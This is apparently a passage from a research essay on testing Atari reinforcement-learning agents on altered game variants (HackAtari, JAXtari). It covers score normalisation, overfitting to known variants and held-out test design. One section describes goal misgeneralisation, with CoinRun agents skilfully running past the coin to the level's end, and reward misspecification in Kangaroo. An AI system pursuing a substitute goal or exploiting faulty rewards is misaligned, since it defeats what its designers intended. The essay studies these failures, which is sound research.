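The first part of each subscript is the game the agent trained on, the second is the game it played, and $r$ is the score of random play.

| Variant | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variant | Trained and tested on variant | Random play on variant | Share |
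|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 | 15% |
| Frostbite, still ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 59 | 22% |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 109 | 36% |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 | 75% |

In Frostbite, the agents missed most of the points that the algorithm could have learned to collect on still ice, even though their raw score fell by only 15%. The exact share is uncertain because the scores of the new agents trained on still ice had a standard deviation of 390.

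In Ms. Pac-Man, PPO agents retrained on the new maze learned it about as well as the usual one. This makes it less likely that scores dropped because the new maze was harder, which the human scores had not ruled out, and more likely that the original agents had memorised routes.

However, retraining can't show whether a misleading cue, an unfamiliar picture or an unfamiliar arrangement caused the fall in score, since practice on the variant should help with all three. A score of 0 after retraining, as in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, is also ambiguous, because the agent may never have found the points.

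### When the variant changes the points on offer

A variant can also offer more points than the original, so an agent may fail on it and still score higher. In Asterix, the player moves between rows, collecting objects and avoiding lyres, and one variant turns the character into Obelix. In Star Gunner, the player shoots flying enemies while a droid drops bombs, and one variant stops the flying enemies in place. The middle column of the table shows each Asterix score divided by the score from random play in the same version.

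| Player | Asterix | Asterix as Obelix | Multiple of random play, before → after | Star Gunner | Star Gunner, enemies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10,212 | 3,812 | 47 → 1.8 | 59,269 | 235,031 |
| C51 | 7,766 | 81,812 | 36 → 40 | 31,894 | 24,856 |
| PPO | 8,588 | 5,594 | 39 → 2.7 | 29,288 | 4,244 |
| IMPALA | 3,543 | 240,218 | 16 → 116 | 166,881 | 878,106 |
| i-DQN | 4,017 | 6,269 | 18 → 3.0 | 55,411 | 68,684 |
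| MDQN | 5,116 | 4,594 | 23 → 2.2 | 63,181 | 190,569 |
| People | 1,358 | 20,384 | 6.2 → 9.9 | 2,436 | not tested |
| Random play | 219 | 2,062 | 1 → 1 | 675 | 512 |

Random play's score rises ninefold in the Obelix variant, which suggests that the objects there are worth more. The 2025 paper describes only the change of character, but HackAtari has separate settings that fill Asterix with objects worth 100 or 200 points, so objects differ in value. The variant might also be safer, which would let any player collect for longer.

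C51's score rose tenfold, about the same factor as random play's, so C51 may have played as Obelix much as it had before. In that case, the gain is not a sign of better play. i-DQN's raw score rose by 56% and its performance change is +11%, but its score fell from 18 times random play's to three times. If all objects became more valuable by the same factor, i-DQN lost most of its skill while its raw score went up. Dividing by random play's score is a rough correction, but it is enough to show that neither the raw scores nor the performance change can be trusted here.

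In the Star Gunner variant, random play scored slightly less than in the original game, so there is no sign that each enemy became worth more. But stationary enemies are probably easier to hit, and an agent that can aim may shoot more of them before it runs out of lives. This would explain how DQN quadrupled its score without having learned anything new. PPO's score fell by 86% in the same variant, even though DQN, IMPALA and MDQN all scored much higher there than in the original. People did not play this version, so it is unknown how much a competent player should gain.

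Counting events instead of points would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could report objects collected and lyres touched in Asterix, or shots per hit in Star Gunner, and compare those numbers between versions.

### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent that stands still and an agent that skilfully heads for the wrong place can both score 0. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two kinds of failure. In a failure of capability generalisation, the agent no longer does anything sensible in the new situation. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

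Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a single route. The researchers trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

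An agent that runs to the end could be trying to move right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. Agents went through it all 114 times they reached it, which supports the idea that they had learned to move right. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and guides learning but does not choose actions. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. So the critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

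The paper also proposes a formal test. It compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$, one in which the agent is pursuing some goal $R$ and one in which it is following some fixed rule $d$ without a goal:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or rule. If the score is low but $p_{\text{agent}}$ is the larger of the two, the agent is probably pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. According to the paper, the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For Atari, researchers would have to rely on simpler evidence, such as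 where the agent moves.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires a substitute goal that normally coincides with the real one, and training varied enough to produce robust skills. Atari games often provide the substitute goal but offer much less variety than CoinRun's generated levels, so many Atari agents are likely to lose their skills when the game changes. The Amidar agents that stood still seem to have lost theirs. A Pong agent that kept its paddle level with a motionless opponent would instead be competently following the wrong object. One cannot distinguish these cases from the 2025 scores alone, so the scores are better evidence that agents fail than that they have misaligned policies.

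The problem in Kangaroo is the scoring itself, which favours agents that punch monkeys, whereas CoinRun's reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues call such faulty scoring reward misspecification, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent does badly even by the reward it trained on.

More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. PPO could therefore learn the intended goal, but in the original training levels, going for the coin earned no more reward than going to the end of the level. Similarly, the Pong agents learned to track the ball when they trained against the Lazy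 Enemy.

### What "understanding" could mean

Delfosse and colleagues end their 2025 paper by arguing that reward alone is not enough to build agents that "truly understand". They don't define understanding, but a footnote defines intelligence, for the paper's purposes, as the ability to adapt to simplifications that people handle easily. One could define understanding similarly and say that an agent understands a game if it still plays well after changes that leave the task intact.

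Defining understanding by behaviour is close to how teachers judge students. Geirhos and colleagues describe two students: Bob, who learns a history chapter by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam, and Alice, who has tried to understand the subject but struggles to recall how many elephants Hannibal had. A new kind of problem would reveal the difference between them. The definition also gives researchers something they can measure, and they can apply the same standard to people and programs.

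The hard part is deciding which changes should count. No player copes with every change, as Dubey and colleagues found when they reversed gravity and scrambled the controls in their own game. The definition therefore needs a list of changes that a player should be able to handle, and that list depends on what the task is supposed to be. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often agree on it.

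Others would object that such tests still show only behaviour, and that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour but were actually smelling the paint. The ability disappeared once researchers controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result, adapting the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice on interpreting animals. For example, an agent that only ever goes up would pass the stopped-car test in Freeway. Adding more variants rules out more of these shortcuts, but there could always be another that passes them all.

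A defender of the behavioural definition could point out that a better test exposed the rats, not an examination of their brains. But the researchers had reason to be suspicious because they knew that a rat's eye is barely equipped to see colour. In Pong, too, reading a SCoBot's decision tree helped researchers choose the right test, though the test provided the stronger evidence.

The two views differ more about success than about failure. Both imply that an agent did not understand the game if its score collapses on an easier version and neither an unreadable picture nor missing points can explain the fall. If the agent passes, the behavioural view implies that it understands the game, at least as far as the tested changes go, while the other view still requires an explanation of how it chose its actions. Delfosse and colleagues combine the two views, defining intelligence by behaviour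 but also wanting agents to select the right action for the right reasons. Scores can show intelligent behaviour, but they can support a claim about an agent's reasons only indirectly, by ruling out particular wrong ones.

### What an unchanged score proves

If an agent keeps its score, the change did not matter much to how many points its way of playing earns. How strongly this supports the idea that it learned the task depends on how an agent with a shortcut would have done. Suppose a Pong agent either tracks the ball ($T$) or copies the opponent ($C$), and $K$ means that it keeps its score in the variant. By Bayes' rule:

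$$\frac{P(T \mid K)}{P(C \mid K)} = \frac{P(K \mid T)}{P(K \mid C)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(C)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent that tracks the ball has a 90% chance of keeping its score against the Lazy Enemy, and one that copies the opponent has a 5% chance. An unchanged score would then multiply the odds of ball-tracking over copying by 18. If a variant only changed the colour of the score display, both agents might have a 90% chance, and an unchanged score would favour neither explanation. IMPALA's score against the Lazy Enemy is therefore evidence about whether it uses the suspected shortcut. PPO's unchanged score in Breakout with red bricks mainly shows that it did not depend on the bricks' colour.

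An agent can also play differently and still get a similar score. MDQN's score in Asterix fell by 10% when the character became Obelix, and the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. But its score went from 23 times that of random play in the original to about twice in the altered version, so the raw scores alone make the agent look more robust than it was.

Agents can also earn points without trying to. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the moved coin, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it would get stuck. The agent did not seek out the coin and often met it only because it was on the way. Langosco and colleagues estimated the same effect by calculating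 how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Without such a baseline, a researcher could mistake these accidental collections for evidence that the agent seeks the coin.

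## Overfitting to the known variants

Once variant scores become a standard measure, researchers will try to raise them, and some of their methods may work only on the published variants. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that as HackAtari becomes more popular, agents may overfit to its particular changes, which would make the test less useful for diagnosis. But they believe an agent has probably learned the intended task if it trained only on the original game and can cope with all the variants, provided there are enough of them.

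Most of the results so far don't have this problem. DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA all date from 2018 or earlier, and HackAtari dates from 2024, so nobody designed these algorithms to pass its variants. Newer agents could have the problem, because their designers can look up the list of changes.

The researchers' reply holds only if there are enough variants and they differ in the right ways. HackAtari has 224 variants of 33 games, or about seven per game, and the 2025 experiments used between one and four. Testing an agent on seven new colour schemes for Freeway would show little about whether it has learned that a parked car is harmless. Variants can also influence an agent in two ways other than through its training, which the reply doesn't account for.

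### Three routes to overfitting

The most obvious way to overfit to the variants is to train on them. An agent could then learn a separate habit for each version of a game, such as holding the joystick up whenever the cars in Freeway start out motionless. Training on variants is not wrong in itself, and HackAtari's developers intended it from the start. One option loads a random level after each lost life so that agents learn to navigate more than one layout. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues suggest randomising a game's look and rules during training as a remedy for shortcuts. But a score on a variant the agent trained on is not a zero-shot result, so their test procedure allows training only on unmodified games.

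Researchers can obey that rule and still overfit by selection. They might train many agents on the original game, test them all on the variants and keep the algorithm, network or settings with the best results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with a shortcut has a 50% chance of passing any one variant, independently of the others. It would pass all seven variants of a game only once in 128 attempts. But if researchers try 100 such agents, the chance that at least one passes everything is

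$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^7}\right)^{100} \approx 0.54$$

They could publish that agent and truthfully say it had never trained on a variant. In practice, agents from the same project resemble each other, which would change the chance but not remove the bias.

In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) show how much selection can matter. They trained separate agents on each of the 72 built-in versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, using Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN. They then tested every agent on the other versions of its game without further training. In Breakout, choosing at random among agents from other versions gave worse results than using the default game's agents, but choosing at random among the three that did best on the target version gave better results. None of these agents had trained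 on the target version, so the improvement came entirely from using scores on that version to choose among them. This is a sensible way to find a good player for a known version, but the result doesn't show how well the chosen agents would play an unknown one.

Rusu and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each version and reported the top three agents from each search. They acknowledge a risk of maximisation bias, where the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

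The remaining way to overfit is to build in assumptions suited to the known changes. A designer who knows that many variants change colours can remove colour from the agent's input, as Blüml and colleagues did with binary masks. The agent then passes those variants regardless of what it has learned. Similarly, SCoBots can't copy the opponent in Pong if the designer has deleted the opponent from their list of objects.

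Assuming that colour is irrelevant can be reasonable, since it does not affect the best move in most of these games. But in Frostbite, white ice blocks add to the igloo and blue ones do not, so an agent that sees every block as the same white box cannot tell which ones will help. Building in an assumption also makes the variants that match it useless as a test of learning, because passing them reflects what the designer knew.

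A rule against training on variants excludes only the first of these routes. The other two are harder to detect because the agent's training data contains no evidence of them.

### How far practice with some changes carries over to others

Overfitting would be a minor concern if practice with a few changes taught agents to cope with most others. The most detailed measurements of this kind of transfer come from CoinRun, the platform game with a coin at the end of each level. They are an analogy for Atari, because CoinRun generates new levels, whereas HackAtari alters existing games.

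Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on eight sets of levels, ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent trained on an unlimited supply and saw about 2 million different levels. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times with new sets and averaged each agent's results over 10,000 episodes, both on its training levels and on new ones. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap was still noticeable with 16,000 levels, and the agents with unlimited levels did best on new ones.

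Seven variants are very few by comparison, although the numbers are not directly equivalent because CoinRun levels differ mainly in layout and difficulty, while a game's variants may change its colours, remove its enemies or stop its traffic. An agent might learn more from seven different kinds of change than from seven similar levels, but it would have only one example of each kind.

Whichever set of levels they trained on, agents with IMPALA's network also did better on new levels than agents with the simpler network that DQN uses, even though both learned with PPO. This is some evidence that IMPALA's network helped it on the Atari variants. But a new CoinRun level has the same rules and goal as the old ones, so coping with it differs from coping with an altered game.

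Even training on varied levels doesn't prepare an agent for a change that none of them contains. For example, Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents generally ignored the coin once it was no longer at the end of the level.

In *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues trained IMPALA agents on several of a game's built-in modes and difficulty settings, then continued training them on settings they had never played. Agents that started with more settings generalised better, even though the total amount of initial training was fixed and they had less practice on each one. Their advantage could last through another 200 million frames of training on the new setting. Larger networks were critical for good performance as the number of settings grew.

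The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the advantage can be larger after this further training than in a zero-shot test. If so, practising on several settings may help agents learn a new version more than it helps them play it immediately. Similarly, Farebrother and colleagues found that regularisation helped their Freeway agents much more once the agents could keep learning.

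A setting that an agent has never played may also contain little that is new. As Rusu and colleagues explain, the 32 versions of Space Invaders are all combinations of five on-off changes:

- a wider cannon, which is easier to hit
- moving shields
- bombs that zigzag
- bombs that fall faster
- invisible aliens

An agent could train on one version with moving shields and another with fast bombs, then be tested on a third with both. Success on the third version would show that the agent can combine two familiar changes, but not that it can handle an unfamiliar one.

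Research on image recognition, another analogy from outside Atari, suggests that unfamiliar changes are much harder for networks than changes they were trained on. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known networks on photographs degraded in 12 ways, and people did better on nearly all of them. When the researchers trained networks on degraded images, the networks consistently beat people on the exact type of degradation they had been trained on, but did extremely poorly on other types. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not prepare a network for uniform noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount.

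Both kinds of noise look like a grainy picture to a person. If Atari agents generalise as narrowly, an agent trained with many new colours might still fail when an object's shape changes. Researchers could test this by training agents on all but one kind of HackAtari change, testing them on the kind left out, and repeating this for each kind.

### Held-out variants and private tests

Machine learning researchers usually guard against overfitting by dividing the test material before development begins. Here, they would use some variants to improve their agents and keep the others for one final test. In the invented example, the agent that had passed seven variants by luck would again have only a 1 in 128 chance of passing seven new ones.

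Reserving variants leaves fewer for finding out what is wrong with an agent. If a game has seven variants and researchers reserve three, they have only four to learn from. The reserved variants also become less reliable as a test with repeated use. A team that tests its agent on them, changes the agent and tests again is using them for selection, even if it never trains on them. If the reserved variants are public, other designers can tailor their agents to them.

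A private test set prevents most of this. The organisers keep the variants secret and run the agents that researchers submit, so designers can only guess which changes to prepare for. However, someone has to maintain the set and run every agent. Outsiders also can't check secret variants for faults, whereas HackAtari's users can find out that projectiles sometimes still appear in Seaquest without enemies. Failures are harder to explain too, because researchers can't watch where their agent went wrong. The organisers would also have to limit submissions, because a team that received a score after every small adjustment could still fit its agent to variants it had never seen.

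Delfosse and colleagues point out that HackAtari has no standard scale of difficulty across its variants. If a new agent does worse on the private variants than on the public ones, the private ones may be harder. Researchers could check this by running older agents, such as the 2015 DQN, on both sets. Nobody designed DQN with either set in mind, so its performance should drop about as much on both if they are equally hard. If only the new agent does worse on the private set, overfitting is the likelier explanation.

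### Generating and combining changes

Researchers can generate new variants for each test instead of hiding a fixed set. HackAtari already includes a script that randomly swaps the colours on the screen, and a similar program could shift Space Invaders' shields by a random number of pixels. CoinRun generates its levels from numerical seeds. Cobbe and colleagues compared dropout rates between 0 and 25% by how well agents did on CoinRun test levels, and found that 10% worked best. They selected this rate by test score, but the generator accepts about 4.3 billion seeds, so anyone can check the rate on levels that played no part in the choice.

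Random changes need checking, though. A random colour may match the background once the program converts the image to greyscale, and a random position may make an obstacle impossible to pass. Designers can also fit an agent to the generator, because the agent can safely rely on anything the generator never varies, such as the coin's position in CoinRun.

Combining known changes is even easier. Suppose a game has ten changes that researchers can switch on or off independently. The number of altered versions is

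$$2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$$

where the 1 is the original game, with every change switched off. Ten of the altered versions contain a single change and 1,013 contain at least two. Researchers could develop an agent using the ten single changes and test it on a random sample of the combinations.

This would be a real test, because an agent that copes with two changes separately may fail when they occur together. Rusu and colleagues tested agents trained on the default game, using an analysis of variance, a statistical method that separates the effect of each change from the effects of particular combinations. They found significant combination effects in all three games. In Space Invaders, for example, how much faster bombs hurt the agent's performance can depend on whether the shields are also moving.

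But 1,023 versions may not offer much variety. Suppose six of the ten changes only affect colours, and an agent's input contains no colour. The agent can't distinguish versions that differ only in those six changes, so it sees only $2^4 - 1 = 15$ different altered games. It would pass all 63 colour-only versions without having learned anything beyond the original game. And if none of the ten changes moves the ladders in Kangaroo, none of the versions tests whether an agent has memorised the ladders' positions.

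Combinations also make it harder to keep the test easy for people. Two changes that are harmless separately may be difficult together. Some changes can't be combined at all. For example, the cars in Freeway cannot both stand still and drive at the same speed. With nine players per version, as in the 2025 study, checking all 1,023 versions would take more than 9,000 people. Even a sample of 20 versions would take 180 people, more than the 2025 study had. Computer time is a smaller problem, at least in JAXtari, where testing is fast.

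### Testing a different kind of change

Testers can find the limits of a built-in assumption only by changing the game in a way the agent's designers did not prepare for. Blüml's agents with binary masks coped with every recolouring, but lost more than half their score when the river in River Raid was made straight. Testing only new colours, however many, would not have revealed this weakness.

JAXtari's developers label each change by its kind and expected effect, so researchers could reserve a whole category for testing. For example, they could develop an agent using changes in appearance and test it on changes in how objects move. But it is hard to decide what counts as a different kind of change. Moving a ladder and loading another maze both change a level's layout, but an agent might cope with one and not the other. There is also no complete list of possible changes. *Comparing deep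 neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier study of image recognition, describes the number of possible image distortions as "literally unlimited", and the same is presumably true of changes to a game.

The more unusual a change is, the harder it is to interpret a failure. An agent can reasonably fail if a new rule makes a different strategy best, because it could not have learned this in training. Researchers therefore need changes that are new to the agent's designers but keep the intended task and its difficulty for people the same. Each published test also makes one more kind of change known to future designers.

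Reporting every variant tried helps readers judge how likely overfitting is, although it does not prevent it. A report should include the variants on which an agent failed and the number of agents the team tested before choosing one. Passing seven variants on the first attempt is much better evidence than passing them in the best of 100 attempts. The same rule should apply to researchers who want to show that agents are fragile.

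Such reporting takes little computing time. JAXtari's experiment scripts already record the variant, the agent type, the random seed, the score and the software version. The software version matters because a later release could change a variant without renaming it. The scripts cannot ensure that a team publishes all its records, and readers cannot easily find out about discarded agents. A team could address this by publishing its list of variants and its selection rule before testing.

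### Whether an official held-out set exists

As of October 2026, neither HackAtari nor JAXtari appears to have an official held-out set. Delfosse and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should test agents on held-out variants, but they published their whole collection. JAXtari has a standard selection of 15 games and a rule against training on their variants, but those variants are also public, so they are held out only for agents whose designers did not use them.

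The closest thing to an official split of the games is the public Atari Pre-training Benchmark, which was designed for a different purpose. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which has separate groups of games for identical, visually changed and different tasks. According to the project's code page, dojeon-ai's *Atari Pre-training Benchmark (Atari-PB)*, agents first learn from recorded play of 50 games and then train further on each group, with 65 games in total. Because of this further training, the scores measure how well agents adapt, not how they play a changed game at first sight. Researchers who want a zero-shot test on held-out variants still have to choose and reserve the variants themselves.
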